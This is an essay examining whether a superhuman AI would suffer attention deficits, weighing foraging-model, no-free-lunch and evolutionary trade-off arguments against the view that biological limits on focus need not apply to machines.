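# Would attention limits hold back a superhuman intelligence?

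## What the claim says and what would count as an attention deficit

In a December 2025 essay, Rob Dearborn wrote that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have superhuman knowledge and also "have ADHD". He later issued a correction, but the remark sums up an idea that other writers on advanced AI share, that a mind far more capable than a human one would have trouble focusing, perhaps so much that its other abilities would be of little use. Opponents reply that people lose focus for biological reasons that need not apply to a machine. Who is right depends a good deal on what "attention" means, because the word covers several abilities, and a mind could have some of them without the others.

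### What the word "attention" covers

Psychologists do not agree on a definition of attention. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, cites an article titled "No one knows what attention is" and takes the term's core meaning to be the flexible control of limited computational resources.

Selective attention picks one source of information out of many, as when a guest at a loud party follows one voice. Sustained attention, or vigilance, is the ability to keep attending to something over time, as a driver must on an empty motorway at night. *Working Memory and Attention* (Oberauer, 2019) describes it as giving a task priority over unrelated thoughts. It declines when people are drowsy or the task is dull, but Lindsay notes that a bigger reward or a little novelty can improve performance even then. So a lapse sometimes reflects how little the task seemed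 worth more than how much attention the person had to give.

Attention control is the ability to keep a goal active, select what serves it and suppress what does not. Someone who sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday and turns by habit onto the road to the office has had a small failure of attention control, even though they knew the way and nothing outside the car distracted them. The usual laboratory test is the Stroop task, in which people see the word "red" in blue ink and must name the ink color despite their habit of reading the word.

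Working memory is the small store of information that a mind holds and manipulates while doing a task. Someone working out a tip in their head uses it to remember the bill, the percentage and the half-finished sum.

In people, only some of these abilities go together. The 2023 study *Working Memory Capacity Depends on Attention Control, but Not Selective Attention* found that attention control and selective attention were separate factors in people's scores, and that only attention control explained differences in working memory. Language models seem to lack even this link between attention control and working memory. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), models took tests from psychology and beat typical human scores on most working memory tasks, but had no matching advantage in attention control. Newer models may well score differently, but the result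 is a reason not to infer one ability from another in a machine just because the two go together in people.

### What would count as a deficit

A mind has an attention deficit if it performs worse than its other abilities predict because it attends to the wrong thing or drops its goal. Failures due to ignorance or to a problem that is too hard do not count. The natural test is to give the mind the same task in an easy setting and then in a long or cluttered one. If it succeeds in the first and fails in the second, it had the skill but did not apply it.

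Suketu Patel and colleagues did something close to this in a 2026 study, summarised in PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. They gave language models Stroop lists of different lengths. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on five mismatched words and 15% on forty. It could evidently read ink colours, so a lack of skill does not explain the drop. But a longer list is also a busier picture, so one would want to test the model on forty words whose ink matches their meaning before blaming the whole drop on attention. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the study illustrates the method better than it describes current systems.

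The clinical diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a different matter. The CDC's *Clinical Care of ADHD in Children* summarizes the American criteria. A child up to 16 needs at least six symptoms of inattention, or at least six of hyperactivity and impulsivity, and anyone older needs five. The symptoms must have lasted six months and be inappropriate for the person's developmental level. Several must have appeared before the age of 12, and several must occur in two or more settings, such as home and school. They must also interfere with the person's life, and no other mental disorder may explain them better. The US National Institute of Mental Health's guide *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* calls ADHD a developmental disorder in which genes seem to play a large role, though researchers are not sure of the causes.

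A language model has no childhood or developmental level, and it does not go to school. Some symptoms on the list, such as getting sidetracked or not following through on instructions, do resemble users' complaints about AI systems, but we can't infer causes or remedies from that resemblance. Stimulants, for example, help people with ADHD by raising the levels of certain brain chemicals, which a model doesn't have. The criteria also don't include high intelligence, so the label doesn't support the idea that great ability brings poor focus.

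### Self-attention is a calculation

The term "self-attention" is another source of confusion. It names the operation by which a language model weighs earlier pieces of text when producing the next one, and it has little in common with human attention. Lindsay points out that self-attention has no obvious top-down component, meaning a part that steers selection according to the needs of the task, and suggests that its closest relative in psychology is priming, the effect that makes people quicker to recognise "doctor" after reading "hospital". König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, hypothesise that small circuits in the cortex may do something similar to a transformer, the network design built around self-attention. One difference they list is that the cortex gets feedback from higher areas while it processes an input, and a standard transformer does not. Self-attention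 is therefore no evidence that a model can keep to a goal, and improving it need not improve attention control. Language models may still have attention control, because a written instruction can serve as a goal and a model may learn to stick to it without any special part for the purpose.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that a superhuman mind would struggle with focus may mean any of three things. The weak claim is that any finite mind must choose what to attend to. The trade-off claim is that beyond some point, more intelligence makes attention control worse. The strong claim is that this loss of control would be large enough to cripple a superhuman mind.

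The weak claim is the easiest to defend. *We Need a Taxonomy of Working Memory*, a commentary on Oberauer's work, treats it as almost a matter of definition, because attention has a limited capacity and "therefore must be selective". Oberauer holds that attention need not be a limited resource, so even the weak claim can be disputed. If it is true, the next question is how much follows from it.

The weak claim is that any mind, however intelligent, can attend to only a finite amount at once. The trade-off claim is that past some level of intelligence, minds get worse at controlling their attention as they get more intelligent. Evidence for the weak claim does not support the trade-off claim, because capacity could stay finite while attention control kept improving with intelligence. A newspaper, for example, has a fixed number of pages, so any editor must leave stories out, but it doesn't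 follow that a more brilliant editor would leave out the wrong ones.

Psychologists have found that performance on hard tasks rises with alertness up to a middle level and then falls, a pattern that Lindsay traces to an experiment with mice and electric shocks. A defender of the trade-off claim has to show that performance follows a similar curve as intelligence, rather than alertness, increases. They also have to give some reason why the work of choosing what to attend to should grow faster than the skill at choosing.

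The strong claim requires all of that, and also that C drop below the level the mind needs to finish what it starts. C might fall only a little and then stop, or it might fall from so high a level that the mind still keeps its goals better than any person does.

### Can a superintelligence be bad at attention?

The definition of superintelligence raises a further difficulty. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the usual definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

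Taken literally, this definition rules out a superintelligence crippled by poor attention. People vary in how well they keep to a goal, so doing so is presumably one of the domains. The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, so a superintelligence could conceivably be bad at judging wine. But attention control is a poor candidate for an exception, because research, management and most other long tasks depend on it. A mind that could not hold a goal would fall short of people in too many domains to qualify as superintelligent.

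A milder deficit is still possible. A superintelligence might solve in an afternoon a problem that would take a team of physicists ten years, yet drift away from every project after two decades. That would count as an attention deficit because its other abilities would lead us to expect better, even though it would stay with a project longer than most human researchers. The trade-off claim could therefore be true of a superintelligence, but the strong claim could not be true as worded.

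One version of the claim is that nobody can build a superintelligence, because attention control would fail before the other abilities reached superhuman levels. This is a bold claim because it has to hold for every possible design, including designs that have little in common with brains or current language models.

The alternative is that real systems will be uneven, far above people in many domains and crippled wherever a task needs prolonged focus. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, give the best support for this reading. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weigh them against each other, on their view no single scale can rank all minds. They call human intelligence "familiar" and machine intelligence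 "strange", because a machine can combine superhuman skill with errors that almost no person would make, sometimes within one domain. They borrow Susan Schneider's notion of a "savant system", which surpasses people in some respects and has gaps that ordinary adults do not have, and they think machines of this broad sort are much more likely than a general superintelligence.

This is a persuasive account of how AI systems have looked so far. There is less support for the prediction that people will keep beating machines at something for as long as the two differ in architecture. A different architecture gives us reason to expect different mistakes, but a system could make different mistakes from ours and still make fewer mistakes in every domain.

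Even if the prediction is right, it gives limited support to the view that a superhuman intelligence would have trouble with focus in particular, because nothing in the argument implies that attention would be the weak spot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own examples of human weakness relative to machines include our very limited working memory and our inability to do two demanding things at once, so attention could just as well be one of the machines' strengths. They also caution against reading too much into odd failures. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, much as people do with optical illusions, but the mistake does not on its own show a lack of general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one spectacular lapse of attention would not show that a system was seriously impaired.

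Their view also poses a problem for the trade-off claim itself. If there is no single scale of intelligence, "more intelligence" has no fixed meaning, and a claim about what happens as intelligence rises is incomplete until someone names a measure. Researchers can use test scores for people, and model size or benchmark results for machines, but a finding on one measure may not carry over to the others.

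### Four questions that decide the matter

Must every finite mind ration its attention? This is the weak claim, and theory can do most of the work on it.

If intelligence trades off against attention in all minds, the most intelligent people might focus somewhat worse than others. The usual measure of intelligence here is fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, which psychologists test with tasks that need little prior knowledge. The trade-off might also begin only far above the human range, so finding no sign of it in people would weaken the claim without refuting it. It is also hard to measure because, according to *Developing a psychological test battery to measure cognition in daily life* (2026), common tests of attention control tend to be poor at telling one person from another.

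Two kinds of evidence can help show whether AI systems lose focus as they improve. One is whether a language model still uses the right passage when its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, is long and full of distractions. The other is how well agents, AI systems that take many steps with tools towards a goal, keep to long tasks. Researchers describe an agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the trade-off claim is right and its turning point lies within the range of present systems, more capable models should at some stage begin to do worse at keeping to long tasks, even as they keep improving at short ones.

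One possible sign of an attention deficit is that AI systems' errors become more erratic as the systems become more capable. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. A system that loses track of what it is doing should often fail inconsistently, getting a task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. But the measure misses failures of attention control that produce the same error every time, such as always reading the word in the Stroop task instead of naming the color it is printed in.

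## The case that more intelligence must cost focus

The best scientific argument for the trade-off claim comes from two psychologists, Thomas Hills of the University of Warwick and Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel. In 2011, writing about drugs such as Ritalin that many people take to concentrate better, they asked why people have not already evolved more focus and memory if these are simply good things and a small change in brain chemistry can supply them. Their answer, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, is that such gains have drawbacks. They grant that a "supermind" with better abilities in every domain is possible, but they think evolutionary theory makes it "extremely unlikely".

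Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel, both writing in 2017, reached a similar conclusion about machines through a different argument. They hold that no mind can excel at everything, because improving one ability weakens another. None of the four says outright that a superintelligence would be easily distracted, so anyone defending the trade-off claim has to build it from their arguments, some of which are stronger than others.

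### How long to stay on one goal

Hills and Hertwig start from the decision of when to stop doing one thing and start another, which both office workers and nematode worms face. Someone picking blackberries can fill a hand in the first minute at a fresh bush. By the tenth minute they find only a few hard berries at the back, but the next bush is a walk away. They would spend the afternoon walking if they moved on after every berry, and searching for the last few if they stripped each bush bare, so the best time to leave is somewhere in between.

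The mathematics is short. Let a mind stay on one goal for time t and gain F(t), with diminishing returns, so that each extra second adds less than the one before. Switching to the next goal takes time T, during which the mind gains nothing. If the goals are all alike, each round lasts t + T and yields F(t), so the average gain per second is

F(t) / (t + T)

and the best t is the one that makes this as large as possible. That happens when the gain from one more second on the current goal, written F′(t), has dropped to the average for the whole round:

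F′(t) = F(t) / (t + T)

Until then, staying raises the average. After that, staying lowers it.

Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T = 5 seconds. Each goal is worth 1 in total, and the 0.6 sets how fast the mind collects it. With these values the equation becomes e^(0.6t) = 4 + 0.6t, which holds when t is about 2.9 seconds. A mind that leaves at that point gains about 0.104 per second. It would gain 0.075 per second if it left after one second, and 0.067 if it stayed for ten.

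So people can focus too much. Hills gives the example of a driver, who has to attend to the right things as they change and will be in trouble if a shiny billboard holds his attention. Hills and Hertwig also use the curve to explain drug studies in which attention pills helped people who focused poorly but did little for people who already focused well, or even harmed them.

Hills and Hertwig do not use their formula to test whether a mind can have too much ability, and the arithmetic from here on is not theirs. If the learning rate doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, so that the mind works through each goal twice as fast, and the switching time stays at five seconds, the best stay falls from 2.9 seconds to about 1.9. The cleverer mind now has the shorter attention span, which a defender of the trade-off claim might cite, but it moves on sooner because it has got more done. It leaves each goal with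 89% of the value collected, compared with 83% for the slower mind, and its average gain is 0.130, up from 0.104.

| Learning rate | Switching time | Best stay | Share of each goal collected | Average gain per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 s | 2.9 s | 83% | 0.104 |
| 1.2 | 5 s | 1.9 s | 89% | 0.130 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 83% | 0.209 |

In the bottom row the mind also switches twice as fast, and its average gain is exactly double the original. The faster mind would gain more than the original even with the wrong timing. If it still took five seconds to switch and stayed 2.9 seconds out of habit, it would gain about 0.123 per second.

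The trade-off claim is stronger if we suppose that a more capable mind sees more things worth doing. A mind should leave a goal once it yields less per second than the mind could get elsewhere. If the learning rate on the current goal stays at 0.6 while the rate elsewhere rises from 0.104 to 0.3, the best time to spend on the goal drops to about 1.2 seconds. By then the mind has collected half of what the goal is worth. Such a mind would leave many jobs half-finished, and would seem distractible to anyone waiting for one of them.

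This is probably the best version of the case that the model allows, but it does not describe an attention deficit. The mind gains more in total by leaving than by staying, so it is not performing below what its other abilities predict. If people had given it one job and it wandered off, the fault would be in its values, since it evidently values the alternatives more than the job.

The model also fits all-or-nothing work badly. Picking half a bush is worth about half as much as picking all of it, but a bridge that stops three-quarters of the way across a river is useless. For such work, the sensible choices are to finish or never start, and a faster mind finishes sooner.

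The trade-off claim follows only if greater ability makes the choice of t worse. Hills and Hertwig give no reason to expect that, and they cite a proposal that, if anything, suggests the opposite. The proposal, which Hills helped develop, is that control over when to pursue a goal and when to drop it is one of the key capacities behind flexible intelligence. On that view, part of becoming more intelligent is becoming better at choosing t.

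### Small gains that cost more than they bring

Hills and Hertwig's other argument, about pairs of abilities, comes closer to supporting the trade-off claim. They compare the mind to the human pelvis, which is a compromise because a wider one would make childbirth safer but walking on two legs harder. They think many mental traits are linked by similar trade-offs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a brain divides one unit of some resource between memory and focus, and that its performance at each equals the square root of the share given to it. Equal shares give 0.71 for each, the highest possible total. Raising memory's share to 0.7 improves memory by 0.13, to 0.84, but reduces focus by 0.16, to 0.55. Hills and Hertwig call this a gain/loss asymmetry, and they regard it as a necessity for any trait that has reached an evolutionarily stable state. Once evolution has found the best compromise,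 changing one trait further worsens the other by more than it improves the first. As evidence they cite the side effects of drugs, a man with a seemingly limitless memory who was bad at faces, and savants, who are brilliant in one area but weak in others.

This gives a reason why focus should get worse as something else gets better, but only if the traits already sit at the optimum. In the same example, a brain that gave memory a share of 0.2 could raise it to 0.4, gaining 0.19 in memory and losing only 0.12 in focus. Hills and Hertwig include a region like this in their diagram, and they say they do not take the human mind to be optimally designed. The optimum also depends on the purpose. A balance of memory and focus that helped our ancestors raise children need not be the best one for designing aircraft, and a machine has no evolved balance to disturb.

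The argument also depends on a fixed budget. If the brain has two units to divide instead of one, memory and focus can both rise from 0.71 to 1. A fixed budget is a reasonable assumption for someone who takes a pill, because the pill does not enlarge the brain. Hills has such people in mind when he warns, in the Association for Psychological Science account, against expecting a drug that helps with one task to improve abilities "all across the board". Extending the claim to a machine whose builders can double its resources requires a further argument, which Hills and Hertwig do not offer.

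Even with a fixed budget and a perfect starting point, a mind could just as well end up with better focus and worse memory, so the asymmetry doesn't show that focus must decline.

### Kelly's rule that nothing can be best at everything

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) does apply the idea to machines. He argues against picturing intelligence as a ladder with mice near the bottom, people higher up and a superintelligence far above them. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he denies that one scale can rank all minds. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic.

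He then argues from a rule of engineering: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." A mind built to do everything would be like a Swiss Army knife, which does many things passably and none very well. His best evidence is the history of machinery. After two centuries of industry, machines taken together run faster, lift more and cut better than we do, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can do. He expects artificial minds to follow the same pattern, surpassing us in many respects without any one of them surpassing us in all.

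Perhaps nobody has built an all-purpose machine partly because nobody wanted one. A port needs a crane that can lift containers and would gain nothing if the crane could also thread a needle. The bigger problem is that Kelly's rule compares a generalist with the best possible specialist at each task, and people fall short of that standard at almost everything. A machine could also fall short of it at every task and still be far better than us at all of them. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay makes the same point about speed, noting that nothing can outrun light but many machines are still very fast by human standards.

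Kelly anticipates this reply and asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence is not us. The question is fair, but as the blogger Kaura points out in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both Kelly and Hoel, Kelly gives no positive evidence that the limit is us. Kelly's own example of a calculator shows that in arithmetic, at least, the limit is well beyond us. He does not suggest that focus would be different. His list of the kinds of thinking that make up a human mind includes deduction, spatial logic and two sorts of memory, but not attention.

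### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem seems to give Kelly's rule mathematical support. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied procedures that search for a good answer by trying one candidate after another. There are finitely many candidates, and each has one of finitely many possible scores. A problem, f, is any assignment of scores to candidates. At each step the procedure uses the scores found so far to pick a candidate it has not yet tried.

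Let Φ be any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen in the first m tries. Then, for any two procedures A and B,

Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B)

Here E(Φ | f, m, A) is A's expected success after m tries at problem f, and the sum runs over every possible problem with equal weight. So every procedure, including picking at random, does equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

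Suppose each of three drawers may or may not hold a key, which gives eight possible arrangements. Ana opens drawer 3 and, if it is empty, drawer 1. Ben opens drawer 1 and, if it is empty, drawer 2. In the four arrangements with a key in drawer 3, Ana finds a key every time and Ben finds one three times. In the other four, Ana finds one twice and Ben three times. Both succeed in six cases out of eight, and no strategy for opening two drawers would do better. But if drawer 3 always holds a key, only the first four arrangements are possible, and Ana is the better searcher.

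If the theorem ruled out a mind that is better than ours at most things that matter, it would also rule out our being better than lizards at those things, because it applies to people as much as to machines. Wolpert and Macready also count tries and set aside measures such as running time, so the theorem does not cover the advantage a mind would gain by doing the same thinking a thousand times faster.

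The argument depends on weighting all possible problems equally, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says nobody should read the theorems as advocating this. A procedure's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when all procedures perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates in any of its problems gives another problem in the set. They think the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to have this property. For example, someone looking for the highest point in the Alps can make progress by walking uphill. Shuffling all the heights on the map would make this useless, but the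 result would no longer be a mountain range.

Wolpert warns that the theorem still matters even though the real world has structure. If we average over all the ways a world could be structured, the same cancellation returns, and a procedure that does well in some structured worlds does badly in others. A mind therefore has to fit the particular structure of the world it lives in.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence that neural networks do fit our world. They measure structure by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a dataset. Almost all the possible datasets that the theorem averages over are patternless and have no short program, but real-world data usually compress well. Neural networks seem to favor simple patterns too, even outside the domain they were designed for. When Goldblum and colleagues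 rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images, networks built for computer vision could still learn from them. Wolpert would rightly reply that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about the world, but scientists make a similar assumption when they expect the next experiment to resemble the last.

Human beings show how widely a good fit can apply. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, points out that our brains still work on the Moon, although natural selection never prepared them for it, because the Moon is similar enough to the Earth at a deep level for past experience to remain useful. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same distinction in a public dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls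 general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from, but accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The theorem rules out a universal intelligence that beats every rival on every conceivable problem, but a superintelligence need only beat people on the problems this world contains.

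### Hoel's broader principle

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, concedes most of this. In a July 2017 essay, since republished on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective, he calls the theorem true but doesn't rest his case on it, because it covers every possible problem, however unlikely. He proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that is supposed to hold across evolution, learning and engineering. He thinks that whenever you adapt an organism or a network to do one thing better, you implicitly handicap it at something else.

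Hoel's main support is an analogy to a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever now lives there. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build such a creature, though we can define it. Hoel says that, likewise, no one brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story, factor immense numbers and plan world domination. He says we should instead expect a "tangled bank", Darwin's image for many species that each fit their own place.

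The analogy is a good one, but its standard is perfection, and a superintelligence only has to play Go better than people do, which a program built for the purpose already does. The superorganism also has a body, which cannot be both small enough to live in moss and large enough to kill a seal. It's less clear why skill at poker should get in the way of skill at factoring, and in many cases skills help each other, as algebra helps with physics. Hoel offers two reasons to think that mental abilities compete as bodily ones do. One is that it was notoriously difficult at the time to get a network trained on one task to do well at another. The other is a comparison by the researcher Julian Togelius, in which none of a range of simple game-playing programs did well across a full selection of computer games. Both are evidence about the programs of their day, so the principle has to be judged by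 what came later.

### Specialists and generalists

Hoel predicted that even if someone built a broad general intelligence, specialists that gave up some abilities to excel at others would outcompete it. This prediction can be tested against later events. He added that generalists were already losing their places, and his example of the norm was one AI to fly the plane and another to filter spam.

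AI has mostly moved the other way, from specialized systems to general ones. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks for whole domains replaced methods designed by hand for single tasks, and how one design, the transformer, then took over across those domains. The general-purpose models of 2026 continue the trend. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, describes current models as strong at code and mathematics, with reasoning that keeps getting more general. He says he would probably have called them artificial general intelligence seven years ago, though he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience. This is his opinion, and he has an obvious interest in the matter. Still, one model that can do both code and mathematics is hard to reconcile with a rule that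 each new skill must damage the others.

A weaker form of the prediction may survive, namely that for any given task some specialist will beat the best generalist. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, argue that AI should give up on generality and aim for superhuman performance through specialization. But the intelligence they propose could learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do, which surely includes keeping to a goal. If specialization leads to such an intelligence, it would not limit AI to human-level focus.

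A generalist that performs worse than specialists at their own tasks need not be displaced by them, either. Kaura argues that narrow systems stop being serious competitors once a generalist can use their output better than people can. For example, a general model that can run a chess program has little need to play as well as the program does.

Losing to a specialist does not show a failure of attention. A decathlete runs the 100 meters more slowly than a champion sprinter, but not because of poor concentration. A thermostat regulates temperature more consistently than any person pursues any goal, but that does not mean people are too distracted to function.

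Hoel has since made a substantial but partial retreat. In a note at the end of the republished essay, he stands by his principle and still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible. But he grants that single systems now do very well at multiple tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. If one system can match people in every ability, then trade-offs between abilities do not keep a system below the human level. Hoel would need some reason to think that they begin to limit it just above that level, and he does not give one in the note.

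### Attention and memory as sliders

According to Kaura, Hoel compared mental abilities to a set of linked sliders, where moving one up tends to move others down. Becoming more attentive might impair your memory, for example. This is the part of Hoel's case that bears most directly on focus, but it survives only in secondhand form and isn't in the text now on The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel evidently cut or changed parts of the original, because his closing note also mentions a description of switching between modules that is no longer there. It would therefore be unfair to hold him to the details, but the comparison is worth testing because it is the most natural way to imagine the trade-off.

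In Kaura's example, improving attention weakens memory. The trade-off claim needs the reverse, that improving other abilities weakens attention. Negative coupling would allow that too, since a mind that improved its memory might lose some attention. But general intelligence is not a single ability. To become more intelligent in general, a mind has to improve most of its abilities together, which it cannot do if improving nearly any one of them weakens the others. Strong coupling would therefore be a reason to doubt that anyone could build a superintelligence, but it would not show that a superintelligence, once built, would be unable to concentrate.

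To predict a brilliant but scattered mind, one has to assume that most abilities can improve together while attention control alone gets worse as the others improve. Neither Kelly's rule nor Hoel's principle gives any reason to expect this. Hills and Hertwig describe a mechanism that could produce it, but only in a mind with a fixed budget and a balance that evolution has already tuned.

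## The case that human limits on focus do not carry over to machines

Opponents of the trade-off claim say that a fixed budget and an evolved balance are features of brains that a machine need not share. Kaura makes the fullest version of this case in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura argues that known trade-offs come largely from being an animal, so they are poor evidence about a mind that isn't one, but doesn't claim that machines would be free of trade-offs. The essay covers thinking in general and mentions attention only in passing, so anyone using it against the trade-off claim has to extend its argument to focus.

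### What thinking costs a brain

According to Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the human brain makes up 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a bigger brain meant more time spent looking for the next meal. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, which limits how big its brain can be at birth.

Kaura adds some limits inside the brain. Smaller neurons can sit closer together, which seems to help with processing complex information. But the neurons of the human cortex are already near the size at which ion channels, the tiny gates that control a neuron's firing, would open at random often enough to cause trouble. A larger brain needs longer connections, and signals travel along axons, the long fibers between neurons, too slowly for a very large brain to respond quickly enough in the wild.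 A larger brain also has more heat to get rid of.

Hills and Hertwig's argument depends on a fixed budget, which animals have because they must live on what they can eat. A machine's owner can buy more electricity and another building, so its budget depends on what someone is willing to spend. This is true even though computers also have energy bills, heat and signal delays, and may use energy less efficiently than brains do. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, a blowfly's visual system uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of information, much less than a modern computer.

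Kaura's claim that neurons are noisy, and that the brain wastes capacity on spare neurons to compensate, is less convincing. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Caltech neurobiologists Zheng and Meister (2024) find neither noise nor redundancy a plausible explanation for why the brain needs so many neurons. A single fiber in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of its preferred feature to within a millisecond, and the primate retina covers each point in the visual field with just one neuron of each type.

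### Room to gain on both

A reader commenting on Hoel's essay on The Intrinsic Perspective argues that there may be a limit at which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but that humans could be far from reaching it.

Imagine that a mind has only two traits, memory and focus, and that the best minds physics allows satisfy

memory² + focus² = 1

On a graph this is a quarter circle, and every possible mind lies on it or inside it. A mind on the curve with 0.71 for each trait can raise its memory to 0.8 only by letting its focus fall to 0.6. A mind inside the curve, with 0.5 for each, can reach that same point while improving at both. The same limit applies to the second mind, but it doesn't force a trade-off until the mind reaches the curve.

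In this picture, memory and focus won't necessarily both rise. The second mind could move to 0.95 for memory and 0.31 for focus, making it more gifted and more distractible. That would happen only if its builders neglected focus, and builders who want long jobs finished have a reason not to.

Evolution may well have brought humans close to the curve for minds made of living cells and fed by foraging, but the curve for all physically possible minds could lie much farther out. For energy, at least, it does. The blowfly uses more than ten million times as much energy per bit as Landauer's limit, the physical minimum for processing a bit. *Brain activity and cognition* warns that no brain could realistically reach that minimum, and energy per bit is very different from focus, but the gap shows how far apart the two curves can be.

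In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala similarly argues that the limits on prediction are real but don't imply that humans are close to them. This is a reply to some skeptics who argue that great intelligence would bring little benefit because the world is too unpredictable. Weather forecasts, for example, get less accurate the further ahead they go, and for many kinds of prediction each extension requires exponentially more measurements. The reply is good, but it doesn't establish how far humans are from the limits, and nobody has measured that distance for focus.

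Kaura argues that human abilities don't simply compete, because someone who is good at one kind of mental task tends to be good at others. We would expect the opposite if abilities traded off against each other, as Hoel supposed. Kaura also thinks that savants who function well in the rest of life would be hard to explain if their gifts had to come at the expense of something else.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Expensive cars tend to have better engines and better brakes than cheap ones, but on any given budget, money spent on the engine can't be spent on the brakes. People may likewise differ in overall capacity, because of their genes or health, and still face a trade-off in how they use it. So the correlation counts against Hoel's sliders but not against Hills and Hertwig's argument.

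### Why we have not evolved better focus

Three years before Hills and Hertwig asked why evolution had not already given people more focus, Bostrom and Sandberg made the same question a general test. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain, for any proposed improvement to human beings, why we have not already evolved to be that way. If nobody can give a good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden downside. They had drugs and genetic changes in mind, but the three kinds of answer they accept are also useful for thinking about machines.

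One argument is that the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors' time, which Bostrom and Sandberg apply to concentration. On the savannah, people needed to notice predators and enemies at the edge of their vision and rarely needed to shut everything else out. We may therefore be too distractible for modern work. Evolution has had little time to adjust, since people have been writing for only about 5,500 years, or 220 generations. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that improved fitness by 0.1% would take 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. A machine that proves theorems in a data center doesn't have to watch for predators, so it doesn't need the same balance between focus and alertness.

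Another good answer is that we value something other than what evolution selected for. Bostrom and Sandberg list the ability to concentrate among traits that may improve a person's life, whether or not they lead to more descendants. Kaura's account of social life helps explain why concentration could do the first without the second. Our ancestors depended on their group, and a likeable person could benefit from other people's cleverness without having much of their own. A toolmaker absorbed in his work might have made the best axes but missed chances to form alliances and find a mate. Developers can reward a machine for finishing its work.

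The remaining answer is that evolution could not have produced the improvement. It can't make silicon chips, for example, and it can get stuck when every small change makes things worse. We might be better off without an appendix, but a slightly smaller one is more prone to infection, so evolution can't remove it in stages. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that this answer works only if evolution couldn't have reached the same result by another route. Some people concentrate far better than others with ordinary neurons, so better focus was presumably within evolution's reach. The fact that a machine runs on silicon therefore doesn't explain why we lack better focus, and the explanation has to come mostly from the other two answers.

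Focus can still have drawbacks for a machine whose trade-offs differ from those of humans. A machine that shut out everything but its task might miss a message that the task had changed. But it would miss the message because it focused too well, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the trade-off claim were true.

### Knowing what to ignore

Sotala's account of human expertise suggests that skill at choosing what to attend to can keep up with the amount of choosing required. Defenders of the trade-off claim have to deny this. Sotala, drawing on research by the psychologist Gary Klein, describes how novices reason laboriously through their options because they don't know what matters, while experts recognize the kind of situation they are in, so they know which goals make sense and which cues to watch.

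Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The fire hardly reacted, the room was hotter than it should have been, and it was oddly quiet. He felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. He knew far more about fires than a recruit does, and that knowledge drew his attention to the three facts that mattered instead of scattering it. Sotala considers two areas, one of them pattern recognition, and concludes that AI could substantially improve on people. A machine that recognized more situations than we do should also be better at judging what to ignore.

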